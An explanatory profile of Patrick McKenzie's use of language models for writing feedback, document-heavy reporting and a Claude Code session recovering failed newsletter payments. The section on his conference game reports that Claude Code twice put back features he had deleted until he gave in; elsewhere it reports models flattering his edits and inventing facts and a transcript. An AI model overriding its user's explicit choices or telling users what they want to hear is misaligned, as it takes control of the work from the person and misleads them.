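# Patrick McKenzie on what large language models can do and how useful they are

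## Who Patrick McKenzie is and how his view of language models formed

Patrick McKenzie, who goes by patio11 online, is a software entrepreneur and essayist. He writes Bits about Money, a newsletter about financial infrastructure, and hosts Complex Systems, a weekly podcast about how large technical and human systems work. Since 2024 he has talked and written often about large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. He argues that they are already very useful and that skeptics underrate them. McKenzie, who is not an AI researcher, bases this view mostly on his own use of models in a small publishing business and on reports from engineers he trusts.

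A large language model, or model for short, learns patterns from large amounts of text and answers requests, called prompts, with text, code or images. Many products give the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions it receives before every conversation. A persona is a named or described reader whom the user asks the model to imitate when judging a text. A hallucination is a false statement or invented source that a model presents as fact.

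A coding agent is a model that reads files, runs commands, and writes and tests code in a loop until a task is done. McKenzie used one, Anthropic's Claude Code, in his most detailed published example. "Vibe coding" means having a model write software without reading the code oneself. McKenzie dislikes the term because he thinks it belittles the work, much as "blogging" once gave people an excuse to dismiss essays. The skeptics he argues with think current models have little practical value, and are a different group from people who worry about the risks of models.

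### Career, outlets and interests

McKenzie grew up in the United States, moved to Japan right after college and worked for Japanese companies for six years. In 2006 he started Bingo Card Creator, a business he ran on nights and weekends that made printable bingo cards for teachers. It let him quit his job in 2010. *Thirty second self-intro* lists his next ventures: Appointment Reminder, which sent reminders to clients of professional offices; some years of marketing and sales consulting for software firms; and Starfighter, which built games to identify talented programmers. He then spent six years at the payments company Stripe, much of it in marketing and communications. He left full-time work there in early 2023 and is still an adviser. In early 2021 he ran VaccinateCA, which tracked where Americans could get vaccinated.

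McKenzie can read code and has run businesses built on it, but programming had not been his main work for a long time when models arrived. In *Multiagent coding is the future*, McKenzie (2026) says he "didn't make it to thirty as an engineer". Writing is the larger part of his output, and on his home page he counts 5.7 million words since 2006.

Most of McKenzie's remarks on models come from podcast transcripts. He edits these for readability with a model's help, so the wording is often tidier than the original speech. He also adds later comments, marked "Patrick notes", so a single page can contain his opinions from two dates. In some notes he corrects his memory. For example, he said in a 2024 episode that the casino company MGM had terabytes of customer data in the early 2000s, then corrected this in a note to Harrah's and 300 gigabytes. In others he describes how his experience has changed,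 and one of these changes is important to his view of coding.

McKenzie has commercial interests in the subject. Podcast advertisers and paying newsletter members fund his work, and some of the advertisers sell AI features. Mercury and MongoDB sponsored his 2026 episode *What LLMs can and can't do for writers*. Mercury promoted a model built into its banking interface, and MongoDB pitched its database to people building with AI. Play Podcasts' *Complex Systems with Patrick McKenzie (patio11)* lists Granola, which sells meeting transcription, among the 2026 sponsors. In November 2026 McKenzie disclosed that he consults on software development for Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that invests on the expectation that AI will do well and holds a large stake in Anthropic. He said he holds no individual positions in AI companies.

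The advertising gives him a reason to be positive about AI in general. The consulting work is a more direct concern, because his client gains if Anthropic does and his best-known demonstration uses Anthropic's product. However, McKenzie wrote in early 2026, in *Claude Code makes several thousand dollars in 30 minutes*, that he was not "a particular partisan" for Claude Code over its rivals Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. He said he had used Cursor a fair amount and had not yet tried Codex. But the November essay lists Codex among the tools he used intensively "about a year ago", so one of the two recollections is probably inaccurate. The discrepancy is small, but it matters because much of the evidence about his use of models is his own memory.

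### The game about birds

The earliest opinion McKenzie has reported on the subject was wrong, and he volunteered it in *How AI reshapes the craft of software engineering, with Yoav Tzfati*, a June 2025 conversation with an AI researcher who had been teaching complete beginners to build software with models. McKenzie recalled the craze for Flappy Bird, a very simple mobile game, when someone predicted that people would eventually tell a computer "make me a game about birds" and get one. He placed this "impressionistically" around 2016 and had not looked it up. He answered at the time that information theory ruled it out, because the sentence did not contain enough information to produce a game.

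The objection has some merit. Information theory measures a message in bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no choices it can settle. "Make a game about birds" has 23 characters, which at eight bits each comes to 184 bits, and fewer after compression. Suppose the code of a small game runs to ten thousand characters, or 80,000 bits. That code has to fix how fast the bird falls, what a key press does, what counts as a collision and how the score rises, none of which the request specifies. A program with only the user's sentence to work from would have to guess the rest at random.

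The calculation leaves out the receiver, and a message only has to carry what the receiver does not already have. Let G be the game, R the request and M what the model has learned. McKenzie's argument concerned H(G | R), the uncertainty about the game given only the request. The relevant quantity is H(G | R, M), the uncertainty given both the request and the model. This can be far smaller, because a model that has learned from a great deal of code already contains workable values for gravity, collisions and scoring. Also, somebody who asks for "a game about birds" has no particular game in mind, so any of thousands would do.

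In the episode, McKenzie conceded the result without analyzing the argument this way. He said that if you asked for a Flappy Bird clone with sharks and water, you would get a working one "basically on your first try". He thought the experiment was no longer worth running, and Tzfati replied that his students had more or less run it. Asking for a Flappy Bird clone is easier than the original request, since it names a famous game whose rules the model can copy. But the 2016 argument was meant to show that the task was impossible in principle, so even a working clone refutes it.

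When a user wants one particular result, the model needs the details that define it. Tzfati told McKenzie in June 2025 that the people who reported poor results tended to have a big existing code base and a very specific change to make. McKenzie agreed that new projects leave more room for an acceptable answer. But a coding agent can get many of the missing details by reading the existing files, and by early 2026 McKenzie was giving an agent loosely worded requests to change his own 14-year-old system.

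### What he claimed and doubted in 2024

Nine months before that admission, McKenzie was already using language models regularly, mainly ChatGPT and mainly to remember things. In September 2024 he and Byrne Hobart, who writes the finance newsletter The Diff, discussed how they used them. In *Bits, Bytes, and Burgers with Byrne Hobart*, McKenzie described being asked at a conference to give a talk the next day on The Dagger and the Coin, a fantasy series he loved. He remembered the plot and the twist but none of the characters' names. He asked ChatGPT for the ten main characters with a short description of each, saw the name Cithrin, and remembered the rest.

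He used models the same way in research. His example was asking about a trader who had blown up a British bank, something to do with Singapore and futures or options. The model might first offer the wrong scandal. He would tell it which detail mattered, and it would then name Nick Leeson and Barings Bank. He would check the particulars on Wikipedia, which in his experience was less likely to contain catastrophic mistakes. He said he had put some form of "No you're hallucinating, try again" in his prompts many times.

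He valued a model as an "infinitely patient coworker" for writing and other desk work. Someone who has lost track of what they were doing can ask it what to do next, and he thought even a wrong answer was better than staring at a blank screen. He also expected workers to interrupt their colleagues less, a benefit that few people were measuring. A question takes a minute, but he estimated that an engineer whose concentration breaks can lose thirty minutes of built-up thought. He offered no measurements for this. Hobart, rather than McKenzie, reported a benefit for coding, which is that a chat with a model keeps a record of the last problem and makes it quicker to resume work.

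Hobart also gave the best example of a model failing. He had asked ChatGPT about companies buying back their own shares before the 1950s, and it told him this had barely happened. When he pressed, it gave him examples that did not match any real events he could find. He eventually found a history of American securities markets from 1929 to 1933 that mentions buybacks repeatedly. McKenzie's cases seem to differ in that he could recognize the right answer when he saw it, since he had read the novels and half remembered the bank. Hobart did not know the answer in advance, so he had to work to rule out a plausible invention. McKenzie's 2024 examples are good evidence that models help people recover what they once knew, but much weaker evidence that models help with questions whose answers the user never knew.

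His claims at this stage were modest. He was "far less worried about being replaced" than interested in how much models could add to what people do. He also said nobody fundamentally understands how the technology works.

### Plans for 2025, and an episode that never happened

By January 2025 McKenzie expected more from models but had still not tested much of it. In *Retrospective on 2024, with Sammy Cottrell*, a look back at the podcast's first year with his producer, he said he had signed up for Claude only that week. People had told him "pretty persuasively" that models were transformative for writing code, but he could not judge this from experience because he had written very little code in the two years since he left Stripe. He planned to use models more intensively in 2025, and to go beyond the consumer chat products and other people's reports.

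For years McKenzie had ghostwritten letters for people in disputes with their banks, in a style he calls the Dangerous Professional, which makes the writer sound like someone who knows how the bureaucracy works. Readers found that they could photograph a bank's letter, ask a model for a reply in that style under the name patio11, and get a good one. The name alone works as an instruction because McKenzie's writing is in the training data. He read many of these letters and judged them adequate, at what he estimated was one ten-thousandth of the cost of hiring him. These letters are stronger evidence than most of what he had early on, because he was judging work in his own specialty, although readers presumably sent him their successes more often than their failures. He hesitated to publish a small tool to automate the process because people in trouble with a bank are often in other trouble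 too, and he expected some of them to blame him when a letter did not help.

He also thought that a plurality of his future readers might not be human. He expected models to run in the background on people's behalf, potentially millions of times a day for a typical American consumer. Given existing capabilities and how slowly companies usually adopt software, he thought the next ten years would be strange even if models stopped improving. He also said he was not nearly the best-calibrated person on the topic.

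McKenzie saw the failures more closely when working on the podcast's transcripts. At that point the show employed a human transcriptionist and used models to make the rough text readable. McKenzie said the models sometimes invented entire paragraphs, even when prompted to invent less. Once he forgot to paste in the transcript, and the model invented a plausible one. It fooled him for the first few paragraphs, until he remembered that the conversation had opened on a different topic.

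Transcription is also the only task on which he has described progress since the show began in July 2024. In a note to the 2026 episode on writers, McKenzie recalled that models had gone from "not very usable", to a first pass that needed human edits in every paragraph, to something the staff still wanted to look over. By 2026 he could have published the output unedited in a busy week without disaster. He described the early stages from memory and did not count errors. In January 2025 he had called raw transcription "mostly accurate", which fits "not very usable" only if the invented paragraphs were the main problem. He now spends much of the time he once spent repairing transcripts on adding notes to them, which is better evidence of progress.

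### From hearsay to use

When McKenzie spoke to Tzfati in June 2025, he said firmly that models could already transform white-collar work, and he compared their importance with the Internet's. But he said he had not yet tried a coding agent. He based his view of agents on what friends in the industry told him and on an essay by Thomas Ptacek, his co-founder at Starfighter, who thought agents had changed the craft of software engineering.

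From those accounts, McKenzie compared the work to having a staff of junior programmers. You hand out five or ten jobs before lunch and come back to a pile of proposed changes, some right, some needing edits and some based on a complete misunderstanding. Tzfati, who used the tools daily, said this matched his experience only "somewhat", as most people ran one agent at a time and checked it every few minutes. He expected that within a few years people would hardly look at code, but McKenzie thought this would take longer, partly because cautious institutions are slow to trust new technology, as they had been with cloud computing.

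After the recording, he added a note at the top of the transcript. By then he had spent "more than zero time" coding this way, on his own summer project, and was "extremely impressed".

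## Using language models to write and report

McKenzie was new to coding with models in June 2025, but he had been writing with them for some time. In the June 1 Complex Systems episode *Getting better at LLMs, with Zvi Mowshowitz*, he compared habits with Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase. McKenzie said he did not consider himself a power user. He described what had worked for him, mostly in ChatGPT, but gave no measurements of how much each habit helped.

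### Everyday questions

McKenzie starts with the system prompt. He reasoned that companies tune their products for a very broad public, so a few sentences about who is asking will improve the answers almost at once. In his, he tells the model that he has an engineering degree and knows he is talking to a language model, so it need not explain that or its limitations. He also says that he treats it like a trusted colleague of middling seniority, and that it should push back when it strongly objects. He asks it not to offer emotional support unless he requests it, and not to end its answers by suggesting next steps.

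Chat products can store facts from earlier conversations too, but McKenzie moves anything important into the system prompt, where he finds it more likely to persist. Stored facts sometimes appear in unrelated conversations. After he asked ChatGPT to remember which brand of paint he uses on miniature models, the brand occasionally appeared in his research on payment methods. When he wants to start fresh, he opens a temporary chat, which neither uses the stored facts nor adds to them.

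People who write to a model the way they text a friend tend to get a casual reply, while those who write like a graduate student get a graduate-level one. To avoid casual replies, McKenzie suggests having a model rewrite the question as a professor would put it on an exam, then pasting the result into a new window.

When an answer is poor, McKenzie rewords the question slightly or pastes the same prompt into a rival company's model. If a kind of request works 30% of the time, he suggests asking three times. If the tries were independent, the chance of at least one good answer would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. They are not really independent, because a model answers some questions badly however they are worded, and this is a good reason to include a rival. The user also has to recognize the good answer. But an extra try takes about a minute, and McKenzie compared this with calling a lawyer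 who bills a hundred dollars for every six minutes.

Mowshowitz thinks a model mostly makes things up when the natural next words call for a source or fact it does not have, so he tries to ask in a way that leaves room for "I don't know". He also suggested having a second model check the first one's work.

McKenzie often gives a model a picture instead of data. For example, he pastes in a screenshot of a graph on a website rather than work out how to export the numbers behind it. He asks the model to describe what it sees before he asks his question. He suspects that the model otherwise works from an internal representation of the image that is less faithful than a written description. Mowshowitz had not run into this problem, though he rarely used pictures this way. Even if McKenzie's guess is wrong, the description lets the user catch a misread number before it affects the answer.

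McKenzie also uses photographs to get advice on his hobby, painting miniatures. He calls himself an amateur and says he was very unskilled three years earlier. He photographs a half-painted dragon, tells the language model that he wants more contrast, and asks how to get it. Sometimes he knows the technique but has executed it badly, so he lists what he has done so far and what he dislikes about the result. With a troll that had come out too dark, he added that he wanted it green but not cartoonish. He said the answers to questions like these were great. He has to state his goal because the photograph shows only the current state of the work. He can see for himself whether the advice improves the figure.

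### Feedback on drafts

McKenzie often pastes an essay into a model one paragraph at a time and discusses each one. This takes longer than asking for comments on the whole draft, but he gets much better answers from a back-and-forth, which he thinks is closer to the conversations companies train models to handle. At the end, he can ask the model what single prompt would have produced most of the value of the conversation, and use that prompt next time.

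McKenzie also tells the model whose reaction he wants. In a June 2026 conversation with Clara Collier, editor-in-chief of Asterisk magazine, he said that asking a model to read like "a normally intelligent person" does not get great feedback. He might instead ask what a compliance professional would find too vague about the daily work, or what a skeptic would doubt most. Sometimes he names a venture capitalist who has published a great deal, so that the model can draw on that person's writing.

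He thinks the imitation of the investor is "maybe 80% right", but he was comparing it with his own guess at what the investor would say. That may be enough, since he only wants objections to consider and can discard the silly ones. Collier found the technique harder to use. She said that much of editing is having the reader in your head, and that it is difficult to describe that reader to a model in enough detail.

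McKenzie also asks models what a text implies. He once gave a model a few paragraphs he had written about an institution and asked what tone the author was going for. The answer included the words "withering contempt". He decided that he did feel contempt but had not realized how much of it showed, and he toned the passage down. For essays with professional consequences, he has asked about each paragraph whether a sophisticated New York Times journalist would think he was implying a particular thing. He frequently got the "no" he hoped for, so he added other questions to test whether the model was just giving the answer he wanted.

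Flattery causes the same trouble when he revises. If he shows a model an edited paragraph and asks for its opinion, it will often reply that the new version is stronger. So he tells the model that he is balancing a few goals with the edits, and asks it to guess what they are and how well he is doing. The model can't identify the goals just by agreeing with him. If he has rewritten a paragraph to sound less hostile and the model guesses that he wanted to save space, the change in tone may not have come through. The model may also have guessed badly, but then he has lost only about thirty seconds.

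McKenzie sometimes gives a model part of an essay and asks what comes next. A correct prediction suggests that readers can follow the argument. If the prediction is far off, either the model has failed to follow the argument or he has skipped an obvious point.

McKenzie does not always take a model's advice. When he was writing a critical article about another author, the feedback from a model was that listing several true things came across as piling on. He asked how the New York Times would handle it, and disliked the answer, which was less specific and had fewer numbers. But it made him see that one item was unnecessary, and he cut that item.

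Mowshowitz mostly avoids these techniques because he worries they would make his writing more generic or make him lose his nerve. McKenzie agreed that models tend to make prose more ordinary, and he does not run everything he writes past one. When he is still working out what he thinks, though, he almost always gets a model's reaction before a person's, which saves the person from having to give the obvious answer.

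### Prose he will not delegate

McKenzie lets models comment on his essays but does not want them writing the sentences. He thinks that in some pieces the writer implicitly promises readers their best thinking. Collier has a stricter rule, that nobody should publish model-written text under their own name, and McKenzie called it "largely true". McKenzie could imagine asking a model to extend one of his earlier analyses to new facts for technical or commercial use, and Collier replied that he should label the result very clearly.

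They gave different reasons. McKenzie said the technology "kind of isn't there yet", because models still invent facts and lose coherence over a long document. Collier agreed, but her real objection was that a model given an outline will not revise it if it turns out to be wrong. She changes her mind at every stage of writing. When she cannot get a transition to work, she sometimes discovers that the two points should not be next to each other and that her outline is wrong. She objects even though she thinks Claude writes better than most humans.

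McKenzie's reason gets weaker as models improve, but Collier's would apply even to a flawless draft, because the writer would still have skipped the thinking. McKenzie also accepts her reason. He said that putting a thesis into paragraphs shows him where his research is thin and sometimes makes him claim less than he would like to. So he would probably keep his rule for essays even if models never invented facts.

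McKenzie is much more relaxed about routine corporate documents. In his example of a six-page report on first-quarter market trends in Asia, someone with the numbers writes three pages and a model writes the other three, perhaps on the markets the person did not cover. McKenzie thinks the result is good enough for the people who receive such reports. The example is not very reassuring, because the author is least likely to notice an invented fact about a market they have not studied. Collier objected that the point of a memo is often to make somebody think a process through. McKenzie conceded that companies would lose some of that thinking, but he said other memos exist only to record that a group was part of the process, and he is happy to leave those to models.

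### Finding public evidence for private information

McKenzie's most ambitious writing project with models was investigative reporting. On April 21, 2026, the US Department of Justice unsealed an indictment of the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a prominent civil rights organization. Prosecutors allege that the SPLC opened bank accounts in the names of fictitious businesses to pay informants in extremist groups. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Southern Poverty Law Center Indictment* (2026), the bank charge is making false statements to a federally insured bank. On May 1, McKenzie argued in *Notes on a non-profit indicted for bank fraud* that a letter from the SPLC's president to the bank was "a succinct confession to bank fraud". He did not need a model for this, because prosecutors had quoted the letter in the indictment.

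He did need models for the rest of the article, which is about Change the Terms, a coalition the SPLC co-founded. McKenzie reported that the coalition held meetings, hundreds by his estimate, to press technology and financial companies to close accounts it associated with hate. He also reported that members later tried to restrict fundraising for Donald Trump. He disclosed that one of the companies was Stripe, where he worked throughout the period. People who had been in the meetings described them to him, and he reviewed some written records, but none of these people would let him print their name and employer.

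His solution resembles what police call parallel construction, in which an officer who knows a fact from a secret source finds it again through a route that can be made public. McKenzie calls his version "ParaLLM construction", a pun he credits to a Twitter user. He told the model that certain companies and non-profits had met, naming about ten of each, then asked it to collect podcasts, social media posts and fundraising letters in which participants might have carelessly described the meetings.

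McKenzie asked for podcasts because he hosts one and used to work in a communications department. Companies script an executive's television appearance closely, but people speak more freely in a long conversation with a friendly host. Until recently, hardly anyone could search those recordings. In Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, McKenzie told Lovely, a journalist, that he got transcripts of Hillary Clinton's entire podcast for less than a dollar.

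Next he asked which items were most interesting. The model picked out a 2021 episode in which Clinton interviewed Rashad Robinson, then head of Color of Change, a civil rights group in the coalition. Robinson said his group had given payment companies lists of white nationalist organizations. He said that within about a day of the group launching a public campaign, the companies began sending back lists of organizations they were cutting off.

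McKenzie then had the model look for Robinson's other interviews with sympathetic outlets, and it found one in Fast Company. By McKenzie's account, Robinson said he showed companies the campaign they would face if they refused, and that he used this tactic 95% of the time. McKenzie's private sources had described the same tactic. The interviews are good evidence of what Color of Change demanded, but weaker evidence that the demands worked. McKenzie noted in the article that a company might already have been reviewing an account when activists named it, and might not have corrected activists who took the credit.

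He also used the method to check a source's claim that activists used terms like "blood money" in the meetings. He asked the model whether anyone in the collected material used flamboyant language of moral blame, without supplying the phrase, and it found Color of Change's campaign No Blood Money. Leaving out the phrase was sensible, because a model told to look for it would probably have found it somewhere. However, the campaign had been public since 2017, so the source could have picked up the phrase there and misremembered where they heard it. McKenzie relied on the source and the press releases together, and left readers to infer what people had said in private.

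He used the model's findings to decide what to read, then read the originals. Collier considers this essential to using models responsibly in journalism. He also had a model draw up a timeline of which groups led the coalition over seven years, based on who appeared together in demand letters and news reports. The timeline helped him decide whose writing to look for, but he would not have published it without extensive review.

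McKenzie's reporting took about two weeks and involved roughly 600 documents. He said he could not physically have read them all in that time, even if someone had handed them to him on the first day. That seems right, because he set aside thirty minutes to read one speech, and at that rate 600 documents would take 300 of the 336 hours in two weeks. Many were presumably shorter than the speech, but he also had to find them.

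McKenzie asked the organizations for comment, and counted 15 approaches to 10 of them in *Defendant, Censor, Politico, Spy*, Complex Systems' May 8 follow-up. The SPLC did not respond. McKenzie later cautioned against reading much into this, because lawyers strongly discourage clients from commenting during litigation. According to McKenzie, the SPLC has argued in court motions that it frequently liaised with law enforcement.

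Only the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy organization that co-chaired the coalition, sent a statement. It denied that it or the coalition had tried to "interdict political fundraising" or suppress nonviolent political expression, and said its letters were about Meta's confusing application of Meta's own standards. McKenzie calls the denial a lie. He cites a 2021 letter in which the center and its co-signers objected that a Trump committee was "soliciting donations" on Facebook and asked the company to suspend the committee's account.

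### What the models missed

McKenzie has described two failures in this project. In one, he asked a model for the important parts of a speech that Robinson gave to Facebook's leadership in 2019, which Color of Change published on its website. The model listed four, which were promising enough that he read the speech himself. The list had left out the opening thank-yous, where Robinson thanked the SPLC for paying for many of the participants to travel there.

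McKenzie considered this a jackpot because, he reasoned, groups that merely agree with each other are not responsible for each other's actions, but paying for travel to a meeting is evidence that they were acting together. The line hardly matters to the speech, so a reasonable summary could leave it out. McKenzie noticed it because he knew what he was trying to establish. He said that models read much faster than he does but that he has a better idea of where the landmines are. Collier thought she would have done a much worse job on this story, even with the same tools, because she knows less about corporate liability.

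The second failure led to a published error. On January 20, 2023, Change the Terms sent Meta a signed letter, on its letterhead, urging a permanent ban on Trump, who had filed as a presidential candidate the previous November. The coalition also posted the letter on its Twitter account. Neither the models nor McKenzie found it. In his May 1 article, he quoted a mild statement that a coalition member had released five days after the letter, and wrongly suggested that the coalition had learned to be more careful. On May 8 he added a correction to the article, and in the follow-up he told listeners, "We were wrong."

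McKenzie had assumed that if he and the model both reviewed the pile and agreed on the best document, it was probably the best in existence, but the model had assembled the pile. His review could show that the model had ranked the documents badly, as it had effectively done with the lines of the speech, but not that it had failed to collect a letter. Reading the originals therefore let him check what he wrote about the documents he had, but not his claim that the coalition had changed its behavior, which depended on there being no later demands.

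To support that claim, he needed a search that did not rely on the model's selection, such as reading through the coalition's Twitter account, which had posted much less after 2021. These are only the misses McKenzie happened to discover, so nobody knows how many other important documents the models missed.

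## Recovering failed payments with a coding agent

In June 2025, McKenzie was relying on friends' reports about coding agents. He spent most of that August building a game with Claude Code and Cursor, a code editor that includes an agent. On January 29, 2026, Complex Systems published his annotated record of an evening he spent using Claude Code to work on his newsletter's billing. The record is detailed enough to check some of his claims.

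### The conference game

McKenzie built the game, IsekaiGame, for Metagame, a game design conference in early September. Players lead a character through a fantasy world, choosing what to do in each scene and rolling dice to see whether it works. In *Narrative, mastery, and character bleed in games, with Ricki Heicklen* (October 2025), McKenzie estimated that the work took about 300 hours over 25 days, or 12 hours a day. The game contains 200,000 lines of code and several hundred thousand words of text, mostly written by a model. As a former consultant, he valued it at $200,000, but he gives it away, so no buyer has paid that price.

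Some of the work went very quickly. For the main adventure, about a plague in a village, McKenzie discussed possible diseases with Claude, asked it to turn the chat into a design document, and gave that to Claude Code. He had a minimally playable version within hours.

Other parts went less well. McKenzie gave Claude Code what he meant to be a complete list of things that could happen to a player. Claude added gaining experience, taking damage and healing. He deleted them, but Claude put them back twice, and he gave in. On the first day of the conference, players who won got an error page because he had tested losing the game but not winning it. He had to work out the winner from the logs, and at first he named the wrong team.

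McKenzie had also written a small program that let a model play the game by typing commands, so he could ask it to play through a chapter and report any unpleasant surprises. He called this a huge productivity increase in *Inference engineering and the real-world deployment of LLMs, with Philip Kiely* (March 2026), but the model evidently did not catch the missing victory page.

McKenzie called coding with AI "revolutionary" in *2025 in review, with Sammy Cottrell* (December 30, 2025). The game he had meant to complete in November was still unfinished, and two of its three acts had no satisfying ending. The game is good evidence that an agent let one person build something large and playable in a month, but weaker evidence about finished software. McKenzie says the experience made him willing to use these tools on the business that pays his mortgage.

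### The improvement in December 2025

McKenzie opened the January episode by saying that many technologists he trusts think coding with agents had become "discontinuously better in December". He attributed this to Claude Code's switch to a new model, Claude Opus 4.5. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a newsletter about models, supports most of this in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026). Before Opus 4.5, he had not used Claude Code every day because he had to correct it too often. With the new model, its first attempt was generally right.

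Willison's account differs on the date and the cause. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on November 24, and he remembers people having time to try it over the December holidays. He also found that OpenAI's November models made its agent, Codex, reliably useful, so the improvement was not only Anthropic's. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, he described the new models as incrementally better, but by enough to cross a threshold. That is compatible with "discontinuously" if McKenzie was describing how useful the agents were, since an agent that makes somewhat fewer mistakes can start saving its user time instead of wasting it.

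Both men are reporting impressions. McKenzie had used Claude Code with an older model in the summer, so he could have compared the two models himself, but in the episode he mostly relied on other people. In March he was still saying that he had "been told" December had made part of his summer experience obsolete. Willison counts two more jumps in ability by October 2026, so the January session is out of date as evidence of what agents can do.

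### Why he had put the work off

Most members of Bits about Money pay yearly, and most of those memberships renew in January. Every January some card payments fail. McKenzie sorts the failures into three kinds. Some come from customers who do not intend to pay. Others come from a momentary fault somewhere between the banks, and trying again fixes them. The rest require the customer to act, for example because the bank has issued a new card or blocked the charge as suspicious. These customers may not notice the failure, because the newsletter has no paywall and they can go on reading.

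If 100 members are due to renew and only 92 do, some of the other eight may have had a payment fail rather than chosen to leave. McKenzie knew this from working in payments. The usual remedy is an email, ideally with a link that opens the right payment page without a login. He estimated that building this would take him one to three full days, and each January he worked on writing or promoting the newsletter instead. He started charging in January 2023, so the first yearly renewals came due in 2024, and he had probably put off the work for two Januaries.

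The work was fiddly because it involved four systems. Stripe had the failed payments, Ghost, the newsletter's publishing service, had the list of members, and Postmark, an email service, had a record of the reminders McKenzie had already sent. His own program had to combine all this, leave out people who had canceled, make a personal link for everyone else and send the emails.

### The session

Claude Code begins each session by reading an orientation file about the project. In the three-paragraph request that followed, McKenzie mentioned only one piece of code, a class (a named unit of a program) called BamSubscriptions. A few weeks earlier, Claude had added code there at his request to remind members about upcoming renewals. He asked Claude to find members whose payments had failed in the last 30 days and not recovered, exclude anyone who had canceled, list the rest on a web page and draft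 an email to them.

Claude first looked for the file under the wrong name, then found it with a wider search. It wrote 809 lines of code across seven files in under five minutes. The web page let McKenzie check the list of customers by eye before he sent anything, which he needed to do because he has no test version of the newsletter, only real subscribers.

McKenzie estimates that this was about 80% of the code, but the hard part was the link. Claude pointed out that Stripe's invoice link already worked without a login. McKenzie also wanted a link to his own site, partly so that readers could see who was asking for their card details. He asked whether Ghost could log a member in automatically, and said it probably couldn't. Claude searched forum posts, bug reports and Ghost's source code, and found that Ghost had let other programs request a one-time login link since October 2024. The search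 took five minutes, while McKenzie was on Twitter. He thinks it would easily have taken a person an hour.

While Claude wrote the code to request these links, McKenzie created the key the code would need, in effect a password for programs. The code depended on a library whose current version would not run on his old version of the programming language Ruby. Claude saw the error and switched to an older version of the library before he got back. He called this the easiest possible conflict, one that would take an engineer five minutes, though harder ones routinely take a day.

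The link logged him in but opened a list of essays instead of the payment page. For the next 15 minutes, Claude proposed web addresses based on Ghost's source code and McKenzie tried them in a private browser window. The first one failed. McKenzie noticed the address that Ghost's own site used, edited the link by hand and eventually got one that worked. When Claude copied this link into the code, it added "/account" to the end. McKenzie doubted this was right, found that the longer link failed, and had Claude remove the addition.

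McKenzie did not want to bother people whose payments had failed a year or more earlier, so before emailing anyone he asked whether the list included them. Claude concluded that the failures were recent because it assumed his account used Stripe's standard settings, which retry a failed payment eight times over two weeks. But McKenzie's account is so old that it was still making three tries on a fixed schedule. He caught this, switched to the newer retries, and asked Claude to look up the actual dates. All the failures were from the last 15 days, which confirmed Claude's conclusion even though its assumption was wrong.

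Claude then reminded him of his procedure for releasing new code, and he released it himself, fixing one small bug along the way. He gives a total of half an hour, which is plausible but perhaps a little low, since his timings for the first draft, the search and the work on the link already add up to about 25 minutes. He later spent another 15 minutes over two days setting the emails to go out automatically.

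Claude fixed the mistakes that caused obvious failures, such as the missing file and the library conflict. McKenzie caught the ones where the code ran but did the wrong thing, or where the answer depended on an account Claude could not see. A less attentive user might have missed these and sent paying customers a link to a list of essays.

### What the agent could reach

Claude Code can ask for approval before every command, but McKenzie says virtually nobody puts up with this for more than a few minutes. Users can also let it run anything without asking, which he refuses to do in a business that handles money. He approves low-risk commands in advance and inspects the others.

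This does not work well for the command that connects to another computer, because its risk depends on what that computer can do. So McKenzie has Claude connect to a rented development machine that he has deliberately kept less powerful than the business as a whole. Releasing code from that machine requires a password. He also withholds credentials that would let Claude move money. He calls the arrangement "relatively safe", but says he would treat it as an emergency if hackers had the same access. He trusts Claude as he would a productive junior engineer who sometimes makes costly mistakes but is not malicious.

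McKenzie loosened one of these protections during the session. He gave Claude a real Ghost key to test with, and Claude sensibly kept it out of the project's stored code so that anyone who stole the code would not also get the key. McKenzie told Claude to put the key in the code, because his old system had no better place for it and building one was not a priority that night. Claude did so without arguing. The key can create login links for members, so someone who stole the code might be able to log in as them.

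He also published about 60% of the project's code under his online name, so that others could judge its quality. patio11 (2026), in *Bits about Money subscription management logic, substantially authored by Claude Code*, tells readers not to use the code because it is so specific to his business. By default, the code uses a key that can only read Stripe's records. A second key can change some of them, for example by marking an invoice uncollectible, so an agent with that key could alter billing records even if it could not move money. According to one comment in the file, this key has full write access, but according to another, its permissions are limited. An agent reads such comments when it works on the file again, so the contradiction could mislead it.

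### How much money it made

McKenzie claims several thousand dollars in the episode's title. He sent the emails just before leaving for the studio, and about $500 had come in by the time he finished recording. He thought it very plausible, though not guaranteed, that the total would cover his February mortgage payment. He does not seem to have published a later figure, so the figure in the title is still a forecast, though a reasonable one. That same week he wrote off $10,000 of uncollected subscription invoices, about two years old on average, which suggests that failed payments could total thousands of dollars a year. But some of those invoices presumably belonged to people who meant to cancel.

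The emails may not account for even the full $500. Some customers would have noticed the problem and paid anyway. Stripe's newer retries, which McKenzie had switched on during the session, would have collected from others. He planned to wait about a day before emailing to let the retries work first, but they run for two weeks. The published code cannot separate these causes, because it counts a customer as recovered if he has emailed them and their subscription is now active. He could have delayed the email for a random half of the list and compared the two halves, although the result would have been imprecise unless the list was long.

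The session deserves some credit for the retries. Switching them on took no code, but McKenzie had left the old setting unchanged for more than a decade. He looked at it that evening because he and Claude were checking for old accounts.

The time saved is also uncertain because McKenzie never did the work by hand. If he compared one to three eight-hour days with half an hour, the agent would look 16 to 48 times faster, but developers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them, as the research group METR found in a trial. The half hour also leaves out the earlier work on renewal reminders, which Claude used as a pattern.

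McKenzie says the job used relatively few of his programming skills, which seems right, but it used a lot of what he knows about payments. He recognized the missing renewals as failed payments, knew to ask for a link specific to each customer, and thought to check for old accounts. So we can't tell much from the session about how well someone without that background would have done.

It is stronger evidence that an agent can get neglected work done. McKenzie had the skill to fix this problem years earlier and knew it was costing him money, but he fixed it only when the job took one evening after dinner and half his attention.

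## The argument that skeptics underrate language models

McKenzie made his case against the skeptics most forcefully in a June 2025 conversation with Yoav Tzfati, when he had hardly used a coding agent. He addressed listeners who thought models were "a fun bit of magic" or a source of spam, and would never transform a white-collar occupation. He told them he was talking about what models could do that day, not in two years.

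His example was Tzfati's three-day course, in which students, most of whom had never programmed, built working web applications. One student, a video producer, made a program that splits a screenplay into shots and generates a storyboard. McKenzie guessed that he would have needed two weeks to build it himself. Tzfati had given the students a good deal of help, though, by preparing a project template and detailed instructions for Claude before they arrived.

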